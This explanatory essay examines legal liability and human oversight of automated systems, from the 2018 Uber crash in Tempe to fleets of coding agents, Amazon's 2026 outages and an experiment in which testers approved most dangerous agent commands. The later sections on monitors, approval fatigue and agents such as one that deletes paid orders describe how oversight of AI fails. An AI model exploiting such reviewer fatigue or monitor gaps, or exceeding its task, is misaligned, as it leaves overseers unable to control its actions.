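### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*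 (2019).

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although Uber banned operators from using phones while driving. She spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard.

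The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them. When the software calculated that a crash was imminent, it delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. By then the crash was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

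Uber had also removed or neglected several other protections:

- About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator also had to log unusual events on a tablet.
- It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving tests, because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
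- It had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They usually looked only after someone had reported a possible violation.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched Vasquez's recordings before the crash. If she had looked down a third of the time on her earlier trips too, a supervisor who checked ten random moments from those recordings would have had about a 98% chance of seeing her do it at least once.

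The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and noted that people are worse at spotting failures when a system rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode before the crash.

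Complacency explains her behaviour more than it excuses it, because she chose to stream a show. But Uber's managers had good reason to expect some operators to do the same. In roughly the ten months before the crash, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, even though they rarely checked.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber staff while the show played on her own phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber (Fox News, *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*, 2023), and none of its managers faced charges. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family (*Navigating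 Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in an Arizona law journal).

Criminal liability therefore fell on the operator and none of her managers. Uber improved its supervision anyway. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. By then a woman had died and Arizona had suspended Uber's tests. Managers might have made these changes earlier if they had expected to be held personally accountable for how they staffed and monitored the cars, but one case cannot establish that.

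### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and of the people who built and ran it.

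One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the pumps that could have helped. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged that morning, and had told workers to use shortcuts when testing valves to save money.

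Elish accepts that the operators' mistakes made the accident worse, but argues that concentrating on those mistakes hides the choices of designers, managers and regulators. Vasquez's case fits this argument only in part, because she could have prevented the crash by watching the road.

Accidents chosen to illustrate a pattern don't show how common it is, and courts do not always punish the most junior person. In *Lifetime Well*, the judge sanctioned two senior lawyers but not the clerk who had used AI. A supervisor can also become a crumple zone, for example if a company names a middle manager as responsible for its AI system but executives choose the supplier, set the deadlines and refuse to hire more reviewers. Punishing that manager would do little to prevent the next failure.

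The best answer to this criticism is to make liability follow authority over staffing, tools and time. For each precaution that might have prevented a harm, a court or regulator can ask who had the power to take it. In Tempe, the answers would look roughly like this:

| Precaution | Who could have taken it |
|---|---|
| Watching the road | Vasquez |
| Reviewing camera recordings | Her supervisors, if they had the time |
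| Keeping a second operator | The managers who decided staffing |
| Leaving the Volvo's emergency braking on | The managers who approved the car's design |
| Examining Uber's safety plan before testing began | The state of Arizona |

Being listed should not automatically lead to a penalty. A supervisor who took reasonable steps should have a defence that depends on what they were able to do. Suppose Vasquez's supervisor had reviewed a random sample of recordings each week, reported that operators were still using phones, and asked for the second operator back. An executive who refused that request to save money would then be more to blame than the supervisor.

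Managers who face liability may write memos to protect themselves. A court should therefore check whether they also used the powers they had. A supervisor who could have taken an operator off the road, but only warned their superiors, would have a weak defence.

### Can the law require what people cannot do?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people cannot, as far as the evidence suggests, do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human reviewer reassures the public without fixing anything.

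Suppose a welfare agency uses an algorithm to flag suspected fraud, and a caseworker must approve each decision to stop someone's benefits. The caseworker has three minutes per case and cannot see the data behind the flag. If the agency wrongly stops a family's payments, the software company can say its product only makes recommendations, and the agency can blame the caseworker. Such tight schedules are common among human reviewers, according to Green's remarks in Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

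Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review and approve the plan. The NTSB recommended something similar for self-driving tests. It wanted Arizona to make developers apply for permission with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the plan before granting it.

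Approval in advance puts pressure on the people who decide how a system will work, before anyone is hurt. But it could become a formality unless the reviewers insist on results from realistic tests. Imperfect oversight can still be worth having. A family who have wrongly lost their benefits may prefer a hurried caseworker to none, as long as the agency does not treat the caseworker's signature as proof that the decision was sound.

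Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not yet apply, raises the same problem. It will require makers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that rank job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much.

Learning about automation errors gives people only modest protection. Skitka's students still often followed the machine's wrong advice afterward. A law that blamed individuals for such lapses would require something that many people cannot reliably do.

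However, Article 14 mainly places a duty on the maker of the system, not on the person overseeing it. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a recruiter approves a biased ranking, these rules give regulators good reason to examine what the maker and the employer provided before blaming the recruiter. An employer might still show its recruiters a slide about automation bias and later use their attendance as evidence against them. Regulators could discourage this by asking employers how many planted errors their recruiters catch.

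### How much choice does an overseer need?

An employer can also make a person's oversight almost meaningless by leaving them nothing to decide. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility by having 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

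People who had only one action available felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six, and feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among the latter three groups. People with one action could have rejected it, but did so in only about 3% of their decisions.

The one-option group also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI always left the correct action available. Restricting people to two or four options did not significantly improve their accuracy, so the only restriction that made the drone safer was the one that left the human almost no role. An employer who gives staff only an "approve" button may get better decisions if the AI is good enough, but it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the result.

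Participants' ratings of how responsible the AI's developer was did not differ significantly between the groups, so the responsibility that people stopped feeling did not simply shift to the developer. This is a reason for employers to state in advance who is responsible for what.

The participants were not experts, nothing real was at stake, and the experiment measured how responsible they felt, not how much others would blame them. A company could also abuse the finding. Since having two options was enough to make people feel responsible, the company could add a second option that no sensible person would choose. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

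### Whom do other people blame?

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied the blame that outsiders assign. They had 250 people read about a partly automated car that suddenly asked its driver to take over, and then crashed. Fifty people read each of five versions, in which the driver was either attentive or distracted, for a short or a longer time, by the car's entertainment system or by a wandering mind.

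Readers recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but they still held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones on a 100-point scale. They rated the car and its manufacturer roughly 55 to 65 points less responsible than the driver, and did not blame either more when the driver was less able to respond.

Blaming a driver more for being distracted can make sense, because the distraction may be the driver's own fault. But these readers assigned roughly equal blame to a driver whose mind wandered and one who chose to read the news, which is harder to justify. They put most of the blame on the driver even when the driver was attentive.

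*Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 people. Participants held the occupants of fully driverless cars more responsible for a pedestrian's injury than passengers in an ordinary taxi, although neither group could control the vehicle.

The pattern is not universal. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether person or machine, and blaming one more made them blame the other less. This suggests that outsiders can judge more fairly when they know what went wrong on each side. An investigation that examines only the operator's phone would leave out what went wrong with the machine.

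Calling someone a supervisor can also lead people to blame them. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants thought the supervisor of a supervised AI system deserved more punishment than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. That is reasonable if supervision gives a person real control, but much less so if the role is only a formality.

Managers can make a similar mistake about their own staff. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) had one person make decisions with help from an automated system while another watched. They compared two systems that differed in capability. When observers judged how responsible the user was for the outcome, they gave too little weight to what the system could do. Douer and Meyer conclude that when a machine is far more capable than its user,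 outside observers such as managers may overestimate the user's contribution and blame people who were right to trust the machine.

Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour. It misses two tumours and raises no false alarms. A technician working alone would catch 80% of tumours but wrongly flag 10% of healthy scans. If the technician overruled the AI whenever they suspected a tumour, the hospital would recall about 990 healthy patients to find one or two more tumours. The hospital might reasonably tell the technician not to do this. But when a manager later looks at one of the missed scans, knowing it contains a tumour, the technician may seem careless.

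Douer and Meyer suggest giving both users and observers figures on how the person and the system perform. A hospital could record how often the person and the system are each right when they disagree. The observers in the experiment were not managers deciding on real penalties, so the experiment cannot show how often such mistakes happen at work.

### Hiding errors

Harsh liability can also lead people to hide their mistakes. Uber encouraged its operators to report their own violations, but its official penalty for using a phone while driving was dismissal. It was more sensible about tiredness, and a month before the crash it reminded supervisors that exhausted operators could go home without being disciplined. An operator who struggled to stay attentive could safely admit to being tired, but could be dismissed for admitting to watching television on a phone.

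Raising the penalty does not solve this problem. Suppose a lawyer discovers an invented citation in an old brief and has a 10% chance of being caught. With a $10,000 penalty, staying silent costs $1,000 on average, while confessing costs $10,000. With a $100,000 penalty, staying silent costs $10,000 on average, while confessing costs $100,000. Either way, a lawyer who cares only about money stays silent. Confessing would cost less only if the penalty for a hidden error were more than ten times the penalty for a reported one.

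American aviation instead lowers the risk of reporting a mistake. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people with another violation in the previous five years.

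In 2001, Denmark's parliament gave air traffic controllers and others protection from punishment if they promptly reported incidents. Controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change. The increase is strong evidence that fear of punishment had suppressed reports, but it does not show that flying became safer. Publicity around the new system probably also contributed to the increase.

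In 1996 Amy Edmondson published a study of drug errors in eight hospital units. Units whose nurses thought better of their manager had higher rates of detected errors. Her explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to discuss mistakes. Eight units are too few to settle the matter, but the study suggests that judging managers by the errors their staff report could penalize those whose staff are honest.

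A similar protection for AI-assisted work could apply when an associate tells the partner about a false citation within a day of finding it and the partner promptly corrects the filing. Neither would be disciplined for the original mistake, though the firm would still compensate a client who had lost money. The partner needs protection too, because a partner who is penalized for every reported error has a reason to discourage reports.

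People may check less carefully, though, if they can confess later. The limits in the American aviation scheme help reduce this risk. A law firm or court could likewise refuse protection to people who had recently made the same mistake, or who admitted it only after an opponent had found it.

### Refusing useful AI

A manager can also avoid liability for AI errors by banning AI. Suppose a clinic's staff misfile 5 in 100 urgent patient letters when they sort them by hand, and 2 in 100 when they use an AI tool. If the regulator penalises managers only for errors involving AI, a manager can escape every penalty by banning the tool, but staff will then misfile three more letters in every 100.

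There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but doctors have reported similar reactions to the threat of lawsuits. In 2005 David Studdert and colleagues published a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of being sued. Of these doctors, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. Also, 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, in some cases by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complex problems. The doctors were describing their own behaviour while malpractice insurance was unusually expensive in their state, so they may have exaggerated.

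Avoiding AI is not always legally safer. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who received advice from an AI and then made a decision that harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. If real jurors think the same way, following an AI's advice could sometimes protect a doctor from liability.

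Regulators can reduce the incentive to refuse useful tools by judging a manager's choice against the realistic alternative. The clinic's manager should have a defence for the remaining two errors if she tested the tool, found it made fewer mistakes than her staff, and kept checking a sample of its work. Holding a manager responsible for refusing a good tool is much harder, because a patient whose letter went astray will rarely learn that the clinic could have used something better. A regulator that collected error rates from clinics with and without AI could at least notice the difference.

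## Can one person answer for a fleet of AI agents?

One person can answer for the individual outputs of only a few AI agents. Someone who oversees more can realistically answer only for the limits they set on the agents and whether they tested the checks on the agents' work. The law does not yet make this distinction, and most of it concerns the company that uses the agents, not the person overseeing them.

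### Who is liable when an agent causes harm?

Suppose an engineer at an online shop runs several AI agents that write and install changes to the shop's software. One agent deletes a batch of paid orders, and the customers lose money.

If a human employee had done this carelessly, the shop would have to pay under *respondeat superior*. An AI agent is not an employee, so the rule does not directly apply. The wider law of agency also fits poorly. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that an agency relationship requires an individual or entity that agrees to act for someone else and under their control. Software cannot legally agree to anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the law also keeps human agents loyal and careful through remedies against them personally. Customers who sued the shop's AI agent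 would have nothing to collect.

They can still sue the shop. *Respondeat superior* applies if the engineer was careless, for example by letting the agent delete orders when its task did not require it. The shop may also have been negligent itself, perhaps because it kept no backups or gave the engineer no time to check the agents' work.

A company can also be liable for what its AI system tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, the passenger could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission".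 It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and a chatbot that answers questions is much simpler than an agent that changes software. But the reasoning applies easily to an agent that promises customers a refund on the shop's behalf, and is harder to apply to the deleted orders because the shop made no false statement to anyone.

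Assembly Bill 316, in force in California since 1 January 2026, bars a similar defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Customers must still prove their case against the shop, which could argue that the deletion was unforeseeable or that the agent's developer was partly to blame.

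The bill covers anyone who "used" the AI, which could include the engineer as well as the shop. It does not specify how closely the engineer or the engineer's manager should have watched the agents.

### Should the law treat agents like employees?

Some scholars would extend vicarious liability to AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to amend agency law so that it recognises computer programs as agents. The people or companies behind a program would then be strictly liable for harm it caused. An agent could have several principals, such as its developer and the company that deployed it, and they could be jointly liable. Customers harmed by an agent would not have to find out which engineer had made which mistake.

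*Towards Agentic AI Governance* objects that approaches like this depend heavily on the common law and leave out other legal systems, such as civil law. These approaches also face a difficulty within the common law because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, vicarious liability traditionally depends on control over how the work is done, not only over the result. The shop tells an agent what to achieve and often leaves the method to the agent. A court that applied the traditional test strictly might find too little control, even though the shop chose to give the agent that freedom.

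Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses agency law as a guide without applying it directly. He suggests that a comparable rule could make those who design, deploy and supervise agents liable, but only for foreseeable harm. Much would depend on how precisely they had to foresee the harm. Few people could predict that an agent would delete these particular orders on a given day, but any competent engineer could predict that an agent with permission to delete orders will sometimes delete the wrong ones. Requiring only this general foresight seems more sensible for systems that make unfamiliar mistakes.

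Strict liability would simplify compensation, but the shop would still have to decide who checks the agents and how many one person can handle.

### How many agents can one person oversee?

Researchers who study robots have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

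fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long a robot can work before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Attention time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again.

Suppose each of the engineer's agents runs for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of review. While one agent works, the engineer can review three others, so fan-out is 30/10 + 1 = 4. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, fan-out is only 2. An engineer who reviews too quickly can therefore run twice as many agents, and the formula doesn't measure the resulting drop in review quality.

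Four is also optimistic, because it holds only if the engineer is always busy and no agent ever waits. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds waiting time to the attention time. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. If the engineer's agents wait five minutes on average, fan-out falls to 30/15 + 1 = 3.

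Cummings and Mitchell simulated one person supervising four military drones. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted number one person could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. Even in a highly automated version, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the reduction was 36%. They also cite research showing that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. With three agents, the engineer would be reviewing for 30 minutes in every 40, or 75% of the time, so two agents would be safer.

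A delay in reviewing an agent's work is fairly harmless if the agent stops until the review, but much more dangerous if it carries on, because a mistake can spread before anyone looks.

The robot research may still overestimate what people can do with AI agents. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, concludes that older fan-out models are too optimistic because they mix up the robot's ability with the human's behaviour. A robot's progress can also mislead its operator. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target but into a dead end. A coding agent that reports steady progress on a badly designed feature is similar, except that the engineer may need to read a lot of code to find the problem.

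Reading is already a bottleneck. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites estimates that AI agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. By those figures, it would take 3.5 to 10 people to read everything written by one agent working continuously. In practice, then, anyone who runs several agents relies on pauses in the agents' work or on shortcuts.

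### What more agents do to the error count

Suppose the engineer has 20 hours a week to review the 200 changes the agents produce, or six minutes for each. If 2% of the changes are defective and the engineer catches 60% of the defects, 1.6 of the 4 defects get through each week.

The shop then doubles the number of agents without adding reviewers. The engineer now has three minutes for each of 400 changes and catches only 40% of the defects, so 60% of the 8 defects, or 4.8, get through. That is three times as many undetected defects for twice the output. To keep them at 1.6, the engineer would have to catch 80% of the defects in half the time per change.

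The extra agents could still be worth having. If each defect costs the shop $10,000, the additional 3.2 defects cost $32,000 a week, and the additional 200 changes must be worth more than $160 each to cover that. But it would be unfair to hold the engineer responsible for three times as many errors when somebody else decided how many agents to run.

### Amazon's senior engineers

In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had a series of outages. On 2 March shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders as a result. A second outage, on 5 March, lasted nearly six hours. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders that time, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

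The Financial Times obtained a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, for a meeting about the outages. The note linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with generative AI. The newspaper reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted changes. Amazon already reviewed code, but a separate approval requirement for AI-assisted work was new, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

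Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In the AI-tool incident, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off.

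The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from an internal document before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or adopted only in part.

Amazon reportedly tightened its controls for 90 days on about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers working on them needed extra approvals and documentation, and had to follow automated reliability checks. Amazon called this "controlled friction" in internal documents.

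No published figures show whether outages became rarer. According to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, a digest of reporting by The Register, Amazon provided no data that outsiders could use to analyse what caused the incidents. Even a fall in outages would be hard to interpret, because Amazon changed several things at once after an unusually bad week.

A sign-off rule like the reported one could easily overload reviewers. Suppose a senior engineer is responsible for eight junior colleagues who each make 10 changes a week, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing then takes 20 hours a week. If AI tools double the number of changes, it takes 40 hours, a full working week. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the preceding months, and the first round mostly affected middle managers.

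If Amazon's account is right, sign-off would also have been a poor remedy for the one incident that involved AI. A senior reviewer might have known the wiki was out of date, or might have trusted the same page. Limiting how far one engineer's mistake could spread would have helped even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

### How developers oversee their agents

The best evidence on everyday practice comes from software developers who run agents themselves. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of these developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

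These developers did much of their oversight before an agent began. They restricted what it could do, drafted a plan with it, and broke large tasks into small ones that were easier to test. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards some read every line, but many relied on shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although the agent had sometimes written the tests.
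- They skimmed the agent's summaries and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer released a feature in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for a prototype, where an error does little harm. It is harder to accept for a payment system, especially with the last shortcut, because a developer who does not know the language may not recognise a mistake.

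The interviews cannot show how many errors each shortcut misses. Most of the tasks were also small. Agents can now work for much longer, so developers have more to review at the end of each run.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers with extensive experience running agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three at a time, and the most anyone had supervised directly was eight. One also described handing small, isolated tasks to 20 agents in the cloud. These numbers are close to the fan-out formula's prediction, but they show how many agents people choose to run, not how many they can oversee well.

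The researchers then built a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention, and tested it with 16 people. With the dashboard, participants completed tasks 63% faster and, at their busiest, supervised an average of one more agent. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at correcting the agents. An employer could easily mistake the higher output for better oversight.

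### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

Many agents ask for permission before they take certain actions. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to do this by default. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of these requests.

Most of the requests were probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

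Testers rejected dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The automated check caught all but six of the commands that testers caught, and it blocked 800 that they had approved. In this experiment, adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943, out of 1,053.

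Anthropic wanted to make the automated check the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with no project of their own to protect. An engineer who could lose real customer data might be more careful. But the decline over a session fits what Parasuraman and Manzey found about attention, and a legal penalty would not necessarily prevent it.

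Users behaved very differently when Claude Code showed them a plan, rejecting 39% of plans, perhaps partly because people disagree with plans more often than with individual commands. Still, people seem to consider their answer when a question is infrequent and they have an opinion about it. An employer that wants meaningful approvals should probably ask for fewer of them, at points where there is a decision to make.

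Even a manageable amount of review can be hard to sustain. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. They found the work more stimulating once they could filter the conversations and choose what to focus on. The group was very small, but many people who approve agents' work would probably also complain about not seeing the results of their reviews.

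### Limiting the number of agents

The simplest way to keep liability meaningful is to limit how many agents one person may run. A limit is easy to check, and it protects the engineer from an employer who keeps adding agents. It also puts responsibility on whoever breaks it, normally a manager.

But the number of agents is only a rough measure of the work. Two agents that rewrite a payment system may need more attention than 20 that correct spelling in product descriptions. An agent can also start others to help it, and a firm could comply with a limit of four while replacing its agents with faster ones. A limit on review load would be better. For example, the shop could allow each reviewer at most 200 changes a week and hold the rest until somebody has time.

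The right limit depends on how performance falls as the load rises. The shop can measure this by planting errors. It would need to plant about 100 errors at each workload to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%.

### Reviewing the riskiest work first

A firm can also spend its reviewers' time where mistakes would do the most harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more of an agent's actions to a human for review can make the system less safe, because routine requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones.

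If 100 of the shop's 400 weekly changes affect payments or customer data and contain half of the eight defects, the engineer could spend nine minutes on each of those 100 changes and one minute on each of the others. The reviews would still take 20 hours. This example assumes that a nine-minute review catches 75% of defects and a one-minute review catches 15%.

| Weekly review | Serious defects missed | Other defects missed | Total |
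|---|---|---|---|
| 200 changes, six minutes each | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 400 changes, three minutes each | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 400 changes, with most time on the risky ones | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

The total number of defects hardly falls, but the number of serious ones drops almost to its level before the shop doubled its output. A manager who judged the engineer by the total would miss most of the benefit.

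This works only if the shop can tell which changes are risky. A change to an obscure settings file might disable the payment system, but the engineer would spend only one minute reviewing it. Amazon's reported 90-day controls sorted whole systems by importance, which is easier than judging each change but could miss a harmless-looking system that an important one depends on. Whoever sets the categories should answer for them and have someone fully review a random sample of the changes marked as safe.

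### Letting machines check machines

Only automated checks can grow as fast as the fleet of agents. Anthropic's experiment suggests that they can already stop obviously dangerous commands better than a tired person. Subtle defects are harder to catch, and *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that Anthropic's check missed considerably more than the company had reported. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

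*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises two further objections. An AI system that monitors agents is exposed to the same risks as the agents, and monitoring can identify a problem without preventing it. On the second point, Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, in which 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor explicitly warned them. An automated check should therefore block a dangerous action, not just warn a busy person about it.

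A good automated check also makes the remaining human review harder. If a check caught 89% of the shop's eight weekly defects, the engineer would be looking for fewer than one defect, on average, among 400 changes, and few people would stay alert for that. The engineer might make better use of the time by testing the check with new kinds of error and investigating the actions it blocks.

### Making someone answer for the system

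As the number of agents grows, it makes more sense to hold someone liable for the design of the oversight than for each output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over time and changes the AI system or how people work with it. It adds a third layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties.

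In the shop, the engineer does the first job, but an executive decides how many agents run, what they may do without permission and how many people review them. Those decisions determine whether the engineer can succeed. The executive should have to show that the reviewers could keep up with the number of agents, that somebody measured how many errors the checks caught, and that the shop responded when the results got worse.

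Firms need to measure whether oversight is working because its failure is easy to miss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can properly review and people begin to approve the work by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

The executive should also answer for what an agent can do before anyone reacts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may not work for agents, and that some actions are impossible to undo. The shop could avoid the problem with deleted orders by having agents only mark orders for deletion, then waiting a day to remove them. That would give the engineer time to notice a mistake that nobody caught in review.

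There are two good objections to liability for design. The first is that it could become another paperwork exercise, with a diagram of the oversight system replacing the AI policy. Testing the checks with planted errors helps with this. The second is that if the executive answers only for the system, the engineer may feel free to approve anything. This is a reason to keep some personal liability for individual decisions, but only where the person had the time, information and authority to make them properly. An engineer who spends half an hour considering whether an agent may move the whole customer database can fairly answer for that approval. If the same engineer has to review 300 routine requests in a day, the executive who arranged that workload should answer for the three-hundredth approval instead of the engineer.

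## How would this work inside an AI laboratory?

AI laboratories run many AI agents, some of which help build and test the next AI systems. The people in charge include researchers who direct agents themselves and executives who never see the agents' output. Laws written for these laboratories put duties on the company, but none of the main ones penalises a manager personally for supervising badly.

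### What there is to supervise

Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at the company in September 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in October in the filing for its stock market listing, which LeMagIT covered in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). According to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who spent 20 minutes a day rereading new code in 2024 would need 15 hours a day to reread 45 times as much at the same speed.

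The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. An automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind the company's past incidents, and the rest would have needed another safeguard.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work.

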